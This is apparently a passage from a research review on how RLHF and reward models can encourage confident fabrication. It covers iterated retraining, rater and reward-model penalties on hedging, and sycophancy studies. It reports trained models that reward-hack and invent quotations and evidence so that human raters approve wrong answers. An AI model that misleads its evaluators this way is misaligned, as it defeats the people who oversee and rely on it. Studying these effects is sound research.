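Iterated RLHF is the usual remedy for this mismatch, and Gao and colleagues worked out its expected benefit from their own curve. Split a total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds of length $d/k$, with a new reward model for each, and add up the gains:

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(a - b\log d) + b\,d\log k$$

The last term, the benefit of retraining, grows with the number of rounds and with $b$, the constant for answers outside the training data. Four rounds add about $1.4\,bd$. The calculation assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round and that distances add up. The researchers expected it to fail when the rounds became very short.

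Retraining does nothing for the errors in $a$. The set-up also leaves out rater error, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

### When the policy supplies the reward model's data

Retraining the reward model adds a complication because the policy determines which answers it learns from. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) treat this as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which a leader commits to a move and a follower responds. The policy is the leader and commits to a distribution of answers, and the reward model is the follower, refitted to labels on those answers.

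Write $\theta$ for the policy's parameters and $\phi^*(\theta)$ for the reward model's parameters after it has been refitted to that policy's answers. Let $J$ be the usual training objective, average reward minus the KL penalty. A developer who cared about the score after refitting would maximise $F(\theta) = J(\theta, \phi^*(\theta))$, and the chain rule splits its gradient in two:

$$\frac{dF}{d\theta} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta}}_{\text{standard term}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}}_{\text{steering term}}$$

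Ordinary RLHF algorithms compute only the standard term, which treats the reward model as fixed. The steering term accounts for how changes in the policy's answers will change the next reward model.

Gauthier and colleagues show that following both terms is the same as ordinary training on a different reward, the *effective reward*:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r_{\phi^*}(x,y) + \big\langle \bar g,\; I(x,y) \big\rangle$$

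Here $I(x,y)$ is the influence of an answer, the direction the reward model's parameters would move if that answer had slightly more weight in retraining. The vector $\bar g$ is the direction of parameter change that most increases the average reward of the policy's answers. The product in angle brackets is therefore positive if training on the answer would raise the policy's future scores and negative if it would lower them.

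Suppose the reward model overrates one invented town, and the labels are accurate. Retraining on that answer will bring its score down, along with the scores of similar answers, so the steering term is negative and the effective reward is lower than the current score. The exact term is too expensive to compute for a large model. A simplified version for a reward model that learns from numerical ratings is

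$$-\big(r(x,y) - U(x,y)\big)\,\big\lVert \nabla_\phi r(x,y) \big\rVert^2$$

where $U$ is the answer's true utility and the squared factor measures how sensitive its score is to the reward model's parameters. An answer with a score of 2 and a true utility of −1 receives a correction of −3 times that sensitivity.

Without the steering term, training moves the policy towards whatever the current reward model overrates. Gauthier and colleagues call the result *alignment collapse*, and in their simplest case it can happen even when every label is correct. An answer in this case is a list of numbers $y$, and the reward model scores it as $w \cdot y$, with one weight for each number. With a penalty on the size of $y$, the highest-scoring answer always points in the same direction as $w$. Training the reward model on that one answer can change the length of $w$ but not its direction. If $w$ starts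 out pointing the wrong way, it stays that way through any number of rounds, because the policy never produces the answers that would reveal the error.

In a larger simulation, each answer was a point in ten dimensions, true utility peaked sharply at one location, and the reward model was a small neural network. Each of 4,000 rounds added five new samples to a memory that held only the latest fifty. Standard training first moved towards the peak and then drifted away, whereas training with the simplified correction ended close to it. Widening the network's two layers from 32 to 256 units largely removed this failure. Keeping all past samples also let standard training approach the peak, although enlarging the memory to 500 did not reliably help. Laboratories that retrain on their accumulated comparisons, as Anthropic did, already have some of this protection.

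### The Llama experiment

Gauthier and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, for 500 rounds of one prompt each. In every round, the policy generated eight candidate answers of at most 32 tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or less) and was trained to imitate one of them. Standard training picked the answer with the highest reward, while the corrected method added the steering correction to the reward before picking. A frozen copy of the same Llama model, instead of human raters, labelled the comparisons used to train the reward model.

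The researchers tested the trained models on all 817 prompts of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Another language model judged the answers blind.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected method against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 |
| Correction without access to true preferences, against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 |

The version in the first row used the frozen model's preferences to pick answers. Standard training did not, so some of that version's advantage may come from the extra information. The other version estimated the correction from how the reward model's scores had changed since its last update. In practice, a developer could use only this second version, and its lead is slight. The reported one-sided test gives a p-value of 0.029, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057.

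Some of the improvement seems to come from abstention. The models were asked what Daryl Bem's paper "Feeling the Future" had firmly established. The standard model fabricated an answer, the "Mandela Effect", and the version without access to true preferences answered "emotional contagion". The version with access said that it could find no information. But it also failed to identify the United Arab Emirates from an easy description, which the other two models did correctly. The researchers selected these examples, which therefore give little indication of how often either thing happened.

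The experiment has other gaps as evidence about fabrication. It used one small model and one random seed, and the "true" preference was a score based on how much probability the frozen model assigned to an answer, so a fluent falsehood can score well. The published results compare the trained models only with each other, not with the starting model, so they do not establish that standard training made the answers less truthful. Nobody measured fabrication round by round, which would require experiments that repeat the training loop.

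### Fresh labels can repeat the mistake

In all of this work, the retraining labels come from the true utility or from a model that the researchers treat as the truth, so the theory covers reward-model error but not rater error. Rater error behaves differently, as the correction of Gauthier and colleagues illustrates.

For pairwise comparisons, their correction depends on the reward model's overconfidence, which is the probability it gives to one answer winning minus the true probability. In the birthplace example, raters who check 10% of comparisons choose the invented town 63.5% of the time, while a rater who looked up every town would choose it 5% of the time. If the rater who always checks sets the true probability, a reward model that predicts 63.5% is overconfident by 58.5 percentage points, and the correction pushes strongly against the fabrication. But if the raters who actually supply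 the labels set it, the model's overconfidence is zero and the correction for that pair disappears.

Reweighting the old comparisons, as Ackermann and colleagues do, has the same limit, and so does buying new comparisons from raters who still look up few birthplaces. Wang and colleagues describe an evaluator as compressing many behaviours into one score, so that a valid proof and a fabricated argument can receive the same score. Similarly, a rater who does not check birthplaces can give the same score to a remembered one and an invented one.

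### The birthplace example over several rounds

Under the earlier assumptions (a starting fabrication rate of 20%, a checking rate of 10% and β = 4), one round of training multiplies the odds of fabrication by about 9 and raises the rate to 70%. Whether a second round compounds the error or only repeats it depends on which model the KL penalty uses as its reference.

If each round starts from the last policy and measures distance from it, the second round multiplies the odds by 9 again. The rate rises from 20% to 70% in the first round and to 95% in the second, and a third would take it above 99%. If every round measures distance from the original model instead, each one applies the same reward to the same starting odds, and the rate ends at 70% every time.

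An anchored policy can still get worse if its fabrications become harder to spot. Raters may check mainly the answers that look odd, such as a town on the wrong continent. Training then removes the odd-looking fabrications first, and raters check the remaining, plausible ones less often. Suppose the checking rate falls from 10% to 5% in the second round, and the new reward model applies the result to all fabrications. An invented town now wins 66.75% of comparisons, the reward gap rises from 0.55 to 0.70, and the fabrication rate reaches 80%. With no checking, it would reach 88%, the most an anchored policy can reach unless unchecked fabrications also become more attractive to raters.

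| Set-up (assumed numbers) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each round starts from the last policy, 10% checked | 70% | 95% | over 99% |
| Anchored to the original model, 10% checked | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Anchored, checking falls from 10% to 5% to 0% | 70% | 80% | 88% |
| Each round starts from the last policy, checking rises to 50% after round 1 | 70% | 23% | 4% |

The last row shows that the same mechanism works in reverse. If raters notice the made-up claims and start looking things up, the second round can undo nearly all of the first round's damage.

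The rise to 95% does not require feedback. Two rounds at β = 4 from a moving anchor have the same effect as one round at β = 8, because the reward gap is the same in both rounds and the multipliers accumulate. A developer could get the same result by training longer against the first reward model. The rise to 80%, however, happens only because the first policy's answers changed what the raters did. The control with a single long round is meant to distinguish these two cases.

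A feedback loop can also arise without any change in the raters. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) studies identity preference optimization, a relative of DPO that scores an answer by its average win rate against a sample of other answers. Suppose a model invents two birthplaces, one with a street address and one without, and raters prefer the one with the address 62% of the time. Against very poor answers, they win 98% and 97% of the time, so their scores differ by only 0.01. Once the model produces little except these two answers, they are compared mostly with each other, and the difference grows to 0.12 in favor of the more detailed one.

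Chen and colleagues prove that, over many rounds, this kind of training can collapse onto one extreme answer if the sampling relies heavily on the latest policy, the updates are aggressive, and the raters' preferences form a consistent ranking. If the preferences run in a circle, the policy can oscillate instead. For example, raters might prefer a town to an abstention, a town with an address to a town alone, and an abstention to a town with an address because the exact address looks suspicious. Gentler settings guarantee that the process settles. The researchers also note that moving the reference model is now common practice and that widely used open-source software supports it.

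For fabrication to compound, several things have to be true together:

- Raters go on favouring fabrications in the later rounds. In the example this means a checking rate below about 31%.
- Something carries the habit forward. It could be a moving anchor, imitation of the previous policy's answers, or a reward gap that widens as the answers change.
- The prompts still include questions that the model cannot answer. New knowledge or a search tool would reduce their number.
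- Data from outside the loop is too scarce to pull the rate back down.

### Model collapse and curated output

A better-known worry about training in generations is *model collapse*, which Shumailov and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024. A model trained on the output of earlier models gradually loses information about the original data. Sampling alone can cause this loss, without any raters. If a model has a 1% chance of naming a certain town and the next model learns from 100 of its answers, that town is missing from the training data 37% of the time, and a model that only reproduces what it saw would never name it again. Chance may also change the share of inventions from one generation to the next, but it doesn't favour increases or decreases, whereas raters who prefer inventions push the share upwards.

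The two processes meet when people select which outputs the next model learns from. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, had image generators in mind, where a user sees four pictures and keeps one, and the kept pictures end up in later training sets. In their model, a user picks one of $K$ outputs with a probability proportional to $e^r$, and the next model learns only from the picks. When $K$ is very large, each generation follows

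$$p_{t+1}(y) = p_t(y)\,\frac{e^{r(y)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}$$

This is the single-round RLHF solution with β = 1. After $t$ generations, the result is the same as one RLHF run with β = $t$, even though nobody trained a reward model or ran reinforcement learning. With the reward gap of 0.55, the rate of invented birthplaces rises from 20% to 30% after one generation, 70% after four and 95% after eight. The rise is slower when $K$ is small. For example, if users choose between only two answers, the rate is 24% after the first generation.

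Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of $e^r$, where $r$ is the reward, rises in every generation by at least an amount proportional to the variance of $e^r$, until the average reaches its maximum and the variance disappears. The final model produces only the highest-reward outputs that the first model could produce, in their original proportions. If confident inventions receive the highest reward, the final model will produce only confident inventions.

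Mixing in a fixed share of original data at each step prevents this. The average of $e^r$ still ends up higher than at the start, but the model stays within a bounded distance of the best one. In the birthplace example, suppose half of each generation's training data comes from a source with the original 20% fabrication rate. Under curation with very large $K$, the model's fabrication rate then settles at about 33% instead of approaching 100%. Stronger selection weakens the protection: with the same mixture and selection equivalent to β = 4 in every generation, the rate settles at about 56%. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) similarly reports that adding a limited amount of real data was not enough to defend image models whose training data attackers had deliberately curated.

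## What raters and reward models prefer

Researchers can test for an incentive to fabricate without training a model. They take existing answers, change one feature, such as the wording, and record which version people or reward models prefer. This can show that an incentive exists, but not how a trained model will behave.

### Plain, confident and hedged wording

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) compared plain statements ("It's Nouakchott") with confident ones ("I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott") and hedged ones ("I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott"). They used a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project, to score 183 replies to questions about capital cities. Plain replies scored 4.03 on average, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between plain and hedged replies would mean that raters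 choose the plain one 99.7% of the time.

That figure is almost certainly too high. The reward model had learned from full answers, but these replies were only openings, such as "I think it's", that stopped before naming a city.

Zhou and colleagues also examined four collections of comparisons, one of them synthetic, that OpenAssistant used to train the reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Confident phrases were also more common in the rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. In direct comparisons, hedged texts won 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than confident ones, while plain texts won 9% more often than confident ones.

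In these data, raters disliked hedging but didn't rate answers higher for added confidence, although a common explanation for overconfident chatbots is that raters love confidence. Raters may have disliked hedged answers partly because those answers were worse, since writers and models tend to hedge when they know less.

The birthplace example assumed that an unchecked invention beats an abstention 70% of the time. If the 9% difference means that plain texts win 54.5% of comparisons with hedged ones, and if raters dislike abstentions no more than hedges, the break-even checking rate falls from 31% to about 9%. Raters may well dislike abstentions more, though, because a hedged answer still names a town.

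A separate experiment suggests why added confidence didn't help. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people only the opening of an AI system's answers about obscure capitals and asked whether they would rely on each answer or look it up later. Participants relied on the system nearly 90% of the time whether the opening was confident or plain. When it was hedged, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. So an invented birthplace stated plainly already has most of the credibility that adding "I'm certain" could give it.

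Other participants saw whole answers and learned after each question whether the system had been right. When five confident errors appeared among the first 20 questions, these participants still relied on wrong confident answers 73% of the time. On the remaining 30 questions, where the wording was reliable, their accuracy was 86%, compared with 98% for a group that had seen five correct answers with hedges. The participants who saw confident errors adjusted slowly even with immediate feedback. Raters comparing two unverified answers don't get that feedback, though they might start checking after they notice made-up claims.

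Confident wording can also come from the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) counted confident phrases and hedges in 10,000 examples from each of four public fine-tuning datasets. Confident phrases outnumbered hedges in three of the datasets, although many phrases were too ambiguous to classify. A model could therefore learn to avoid hedging before any rater compares its answers.

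### Factual errors and refusals

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) measured how much different faults lower a rater's overall score. One group of crowdworkers marked 900 texts for ten kinds of error, and a second group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. In a regression of the scores on the errors, refusing to answer lowered the score most, and factual errors much less.

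This ordering would favour an invented birthplace over "I don't know", but it comes from tasks such as summarising a supplied article, where refusing is clearly a failure. When a model cannot name an obscure scientist's birthplace, "I don't know" may be the best available answer. The regression also used errors that crowdworkers had noticed, so it provides little evidence about errors that nobody caught.

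In a second experiment, the researchers told models to write either authoritatively or cautiously, then checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves as an approximate expert standard. Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for authoritative text and smaller for cautious text. Crowdworkers also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. Crowdworkers thus missed errors in authoritative text and may have reported errors in cautious text that were not there.

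Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and overall quality scores, while Zhou and colleagues found that raters give no credit for added confidence. These findings do not necessarily conflict, because Zhou and colleagues counted particular phrases, while Hosking and colleagues asked people how assertive a whole text sounded. A plain statement can sound assertive without any such phrase. The correlation also does not establish that assertiveness raises quality scores, since a good answer may sound more assertive because it is good.

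The cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. The researchers excluded refusals from the main comparison of errors, but a developer who wants models to abstain more cannot exclude them from training, where each one would count against caution.

### Well-written falsehoods

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied cases where a rater must choose between a falsehood and a correction. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. For each misconception, a language model wrote 4,096 answers agreeing with it, and a preference model (another name for a reward model) selected the most convincing. The researchers compared this answer with a bare correction and with one that explained the mistake.

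The preference model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the falsehood above the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. When the correction included an explanation, the model usually scored it above the falsehood, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the falsehood higher 45% of the time. An abstention about a birthplace resembles the bare correction, since it is short and there may be little to explain.

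Five crowdworkers also compared each falsehood with a correction that included an explanation. They tended to choose the correction, but did so less reliably for harder misconceptions. The false beliefs were not their own, so flattery cannot explain their mistakes. The test was deliberately harsher than ordinary training, which rarely presents a rater with the best of 4,096 attempts at a convincing falsehood.

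Sharma and colleagues then used the preference model to select among answers from a model they had instructed to agree with the user. Selection made the answers more truthful on average, despite the preference model's errors. On the hardest misconceptions, however, about 75% of the selected answers still endorsed the falsehood, compared with about 25% for an ideal selector that picked a truthful answer whenever one was available.

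Ordinary preference data mildly favour answers that agree with the user's beliefs. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 label 15,000 of Anthropic's comparisons for 23 features and fitted a model to predict the raters' choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, but truthfulness also raised an answer's chance of being preferred, and no single feature changed that chance by more than about 6%. Because GPT-4 judged truthfulness by reading the answers, the labels would miss any fabrication it could not recognise.

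*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that across three sets of human comparisons, the preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. These data do not support a general claim that raters reward flattery, although particular topics or rating instructions may still lead them to do so.

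### Reward models and stated confidence

Some reward models give higher scores to answers that state high confidence. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to answers from a standard test set for reward models. When two copies of an answer differed only in this number, the models consistently scored the copy with a confidence of 7 to 10 above the copy with a confidence of 0 to 3, whether the answer was good or bad. When the better answer had a low rating and the worse one a high rating, the models picked the worse answer much more often than they did without the ratings.

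These pairs compare high confidence with low confidence and include no baseline copy without a confidence score. The result could come from a preference for high scores or a penalty on low ones. A penalty on low scores would match the human raters' dislike of hedging.

Leng and colleagues propose two remedies, both for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement-learning algorithm that RLHF most often uses. One retrains the reward model on copies of old comparisons, so that a high confidence rating raises the score of an answer that raters chose and lowers the score of one they rejected. The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during training:

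$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)\,(s - 0.5)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the score of the answer without its confidence rating, $\bar r$ is a running average of recent scores, and $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If the average is 2, an answer that scores 3 receives 3.8 when the model states a confidence of 0.9, and 2.2 when it states 0.1. For an answer that scores 1, the same two ratings give 0.2 and 1.8, so the model receives more when it states low confidence.

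In tests with two models on six datasets, both remedies brought stated confidence closer to accuracy than ordinary PPO did, and accuracy stayed about the same or improved. On one set of school mathematics problems, the first remedy reduced one model's average gap between confidence and accuracy by 6.44 percentage points.

Neither remedy needs an answer key, which makes both easier to apply but also limits them, because they treat a high score or a rater's choice as a sign that an answer is correct. If birthplaces that no one has checked score above average, the adjusted reward would encourage the model to state high confidence in them.

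More recent reward models still penalise hedging. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the one that led a public ranking at the time and the OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had used. This time the replies were complete, and began with either "The answer is" or "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". The questions covered general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.

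All five models scored a wrong answer higher when it was direct than when it was hedged. Their accuracy at picking the correct answer over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6% when only the correct answer was hedged. These results are stronger evidence of an incentive than the earlier scores for bare openings, but they don't cover the choice between a false answer and an abstention.

Fein and colleagues reduced this penalty without retraining. They averaged the difference between the models' activations (the numbers that a network computes as it reads a text) for hedged and direct versions of the same answers, and removed that component before scoring. Each model then tended to score direct wording higher on questions where it had ranked the correct answer first, and hedged wording higher where it had not. The models evidently had some information about their own reliability that the penalty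 had been masking. But the researchers chose questions on which the models had some competence, and few models would have any such information about an obscure birthplace.

The correction also had side effects that varied by reward model. For one model, the full correction raised the correlation between the confidence label it favoured and whether it had ranked the correct answer first from 0.18 to 0.39. For another, the correlation fell from 0.35 to 0.13, and only a weaker version of the correction avoided this drop.

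Shapira and colleagues also found that a wrong suggestion from the user shifts reward models' scores. On questions where the models had ranked the correct answer first, such a suggestion led them to favour the wrong one in 24% to 63% of cases, depending on the model. Removing one component of the activations did not fix this, because it also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right.

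### Where the models depart from people

A penalty on hedging could come from the raters or from the reward model's own errors. Separating the two requires showing people and models the same pairs of answers. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. They used GPT-4o to write pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, and collected three human votes on each of 100 pairs per feature. They then compared the majority vote with the choices of four reward models and three AI judges, which are general language models used to choose between answers.

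The models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. Among the reward models, conflict exceeded 50% for vagueness and jargon but was about 15% for list formatting. On average, the five features correlated slightly negatively with the human choices (−0.12) and positively with a reward model's choices (+0.36), so much of the conflict is reward-model error.

Part of the error may have started as a small imbalance in the training data. When only one of two answers contained jargon, raters chose the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained the reward models with extra pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature lost, and the conflict rate fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The rate fell most for vagueness and jargon, but rose slightly for list formatting and agreement.

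The five features don't include falsehood, and the preference for vagueness may even discourage fabrication. A vague answer here makes many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. A reward model that favours such answers might prefer a paragraph about the scientist's "formative years in Europe" to an invented town with a street address. That paragraph could still be unsupported, but it would be harder to refute.

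AI judges penalise hedging too. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five of them on marking an answer right or wrong against a reference answer, and on picking the correct one of two answers without a reference. The researchers added hedges without changing the content.

| AI judge | Correct answers marked right: plain | Same answers, hedged | Correct answer picked over a plain wrong one: plain | Same choice, correct answer hedged |
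|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 77.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 88.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 93.3% | 88.3% |

The first two columns of percentages are for answers that GPT-4 wrote. In the second test, confident phrases in the correct answer also lowered every judge's accuracy, though by less than hedges did. Zhou and colleagues found the same order, with plain wording first, confident wording second and hedged wording last.

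The penalty for hedging can reverse a ranking of models. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, a stronger GPT model beat a weaker one in 58.6% of comparisons. With hedges added to its answers, the stronger model won only 22.8%. These judges date from 2024, and newer ones may do better, since the effect was generally smaller in larger models.

People with the same reference answers did not show this bias. Nine annotators marked 100 answers, with three people each marking the plain, confident and hedged versions, and their accuracy was 87.3%, 87.3% and 87.0% respectively. Someone who has the correct answer does not need to use tone as a clue. However, these annotators were judging correctness, and a person who knows both answers are right may still prefer the one without the hedge.

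### Time, tools and agreement

Raters' working conditions vary a great deal between studies. Sharma and colleagues did not let their crowdworkers use the internet or other fact-checking tools, because they wanted to know how well non-experts judge without help. For most of their comparisons, Bharadwaj and colleagues recruited people who had passed a screening test for AI rating work and required a written reason for each choice. They paid these raters a dollar for a task of three to four minutes, which left little time to look up obscure facts such as a person's birthplace.

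Raters agree more about refusals than about factual errors. Hosking and colleagues report agreement scores of 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors, on a scale that corrects for chance and on which 1 means complete agreement. They attribute the difference to effort, since refusals are obvious but factual errors take work to find. A reward model therefore gets a noisier training signal against factual errors than against refusals.

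People do not agree completely even when they have the correct answer. In the study of AI judges, chance-corrected agreement between annotators was 0.79 for plain answers and 0.68 for hedged ones. A hedge may leave doubt about whether the answer counts as a claim.

Raters told to judge truthfulness do not always do so. Hosking and colleagues told crowdworkers to mark an answer as factually wrong only if its content was false, regardless of the request. As an attention check, they sometimes paired a request with an answer to a different one. The crowdworkers marked these answers as less factual, even though the mismatch did not affect whether they were true. The researchers suspect that people first form an overall impression, which then influences how they judge each error.

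Raters without expertise may also fail to notice errors in text they read closely. In *Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design* (2025), physics students received AI feedback on their solutions to problems. Two human assessors found errors in 13 of 64 pieces of feedback, but only two students mentioned any in their written comments. When rating correctness, students gave correct feedback an average of 4.3 and incorrect feedback 4.0. Only nine students rated incorrect feedback, too few to exclude a moderate difference, but the ratings would have been a poor guide to which feedback was wrong.

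These figures describe how much time and help raters had, or how well they judged, not how often they checked claims. They also come from research studies, and conditions may differ at the companies that supply ratings for commercial chatbots. To compare real raters with the 31% threshold in the birthplace example, a study would have to record whether each rater looked up the claim before choosing. It would also have to pair invented answers with a plain "I don't know", because the tests of hedging all used answers that still made a claim.

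## Models compared before and after preference training

If raters prefer a confident invention to "I don't know", a model trained on their choices should behave differently from the same model before that training. Several groups have compared the two, and their results depend heavily on which earlier version of the model they use as the baseline and what they count as an error.

### Wrong answers that convince more people

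Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes a model right more often or only more convincing. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models. The first, based on Llama 2, answered questions about long passages from the reading-comprehension dataset QuALITY by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The second, based on DeepSeek-Coder, wrote Python programs for problems from the APPS collection. Both tasks have a way to check answers. Several readers with no time limit had determined the right option for each question, and each programming problem comes with an average of 34 tests.

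The reading model trained in separate runs against two reward models, one trained on people's evaluations of answers and arguments for this task and the other on about 39,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies. There were too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so a program was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for its problem. This imitated the raters, who had mostly written two or three simple tests of their own in a pilot study. The two-test reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters' verdicts, nearly as high as the 0.63 between raters.

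The researchers then sampled 250 questions per task and had people judge answers from before and after RLHF, without telling them which was which. Thirty-five raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes for each reading question. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters approved |
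|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in difficulty cannot explain its results. Raters also spent no less time checking answers after training. They used the full three minutes on reading questions in both cases, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). Depending on the set-up, between 71% and 90% of raters made more mistakes on the trained model's answers.

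Both versions of the reading model made up evidence. Before RLHF, the invented evidence was sometimes nonsense or supported the other option. After RLHF, it was more convincing. Asked about the finances of open-access journals, the trained model defended the wrong option with invented quotations that named researchers and gave dates and dollar amounts. One rater agreed because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The trained model also argued more consistently, whereas the earlier version might start by defending one option and end by defending the other. Wen and colleagues did not count fabrications, so it is unknown whether they also became more common.

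The raters had the passage in front of them and could have searched it for every quotation. But the average passage is about 5,000 tokens long, which takes most people well over ten minutes to read, so the human part of the experiment tests what happens when raters have too little time. This differs from judging a claim about an obscure scientist's birthplace, where a rater may have plenty of time and still find no record of it.

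In the programming task, raters did check the programs, but their checks became less effective after preference training. Wrong programs from the earlier model typically failed the first test a rater wrote, while those from the trained model could pass all three to five of the rater's tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the rater tried but only 26.8% of the full set. The rater caught the earlier model's program as wrong, though it would have passed 58.3% of the full set. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so raters had to rely on tests instead of following the logic. The birthplace example assumed that a checked fabrication nearly always loses. If training also makes checks less reliable, the break-even checking rate rises.

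### What the model itself could read

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found a serious problem with the reading result in the experiment's code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* During RLHF, the software cut each story off after a few hundred tokens before it reached the policy. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened stories and rated 86 to 88% of the questions as unanswerable from the shortened versions. The reward models received only the question, the options and the argument, with none of the story.

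Under those conditions, the policy could not learn to answer correctly, and no reward model could have determined whether its answers were correct. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code with the general reward model, the trained policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time and then argued for it. Even the supplied SFT model picked B in 88.5% of cases.

They then fixed the set-up by giving the policy and the reward model the whole story, replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and letting the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original. To see which changes mattered, they kept the new model and the reasoning but cut the stories short again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as reward rose. The missing text therefore accounts for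 most of the lost accuracy, while the older model or the lack of reasoning contributed to the reward hacking.

The repaired experiment also has limits. Chandna and colleagues could do only a few runs, did not test the task-specific reward model, and did not repeat the human study. The 28% of answers that were still wrong may have become more persuasive. Their objection to the programming task is also weaker. The software cut roughly a third of the problem descriptions and capped programs at 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. But in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique, they write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect.

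Wen's team replied there that truncation is common in popular training software, and that they had hidden the story from the task-specific reward model on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. The original paper had mentioned neither and had presented the set-up as standard practice. The reading result is now weak evidence about ordinary RLHF on questions that the model can answer.

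The flaw makes the experiment informative about fabrication. A policy without access to the story, judged by a reward model that also lacks it, is in much the same position as a chatbot asked for an obscure birthplace. It has no way to find the correct answer, so it raises its score by giving plausible ones. Once the answer was in the text provided, answers based on that text scored higher, and training moved the policy toward them. Together, the two versions suggest that RLHF makes arguments for guesses more convincing when neither model can determine the correct answer and improves accuracy when both can, though two versions of a single experiment are thin evidence.

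### Confident errors at each stage of training

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, asked instead how sure a model is when it is wrong. They tested checkpoints (saved versions) of Tülu 3, an openly documented 8-billion-parameter model built on Meta's Llama 3.1. Its developers released a checkpoint after every training stage: SFT, then DPO, then *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which a program rather than a rater checks each answer. The test had 22,267 factual questions, of which 12,509 were about people, works and places of varying obscurity and the rest came from trivia enthusiasts.

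Confidence here means the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model assigns to the tokens of its answer. Huang and colleagues call an answer confident above a threshold of 0.95. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.90 have a mean of 0.953, just above that threshold. The measure doesn't depend on whether the answer is worded confidently. The prompts asked for only a name, so a guess and a remembered name would look the same to a reader.

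| Checkpoint | Confident and wrong | Confident and right | Wrong share of confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63 (0.28%) | 6.49% | 4% |
| After SFT | 258 (1.16%) | 13.25% | 8% |
| After DPO | 621 (2.79%) | 21.29% | 12% |
| After RLVR | 852 (3.83%) | 24.62% | 13% |

The number of confident errors grew more than thirteenfold, while the number of correct confident answers nearly quadrupled. The risk that a confident answer was wrong therefore roughly tripled, from about 4% for the base model (0.28 / (0.28 + 6.49)) to about 13% for the final model (3.83 / (3.83 + 24.62)).

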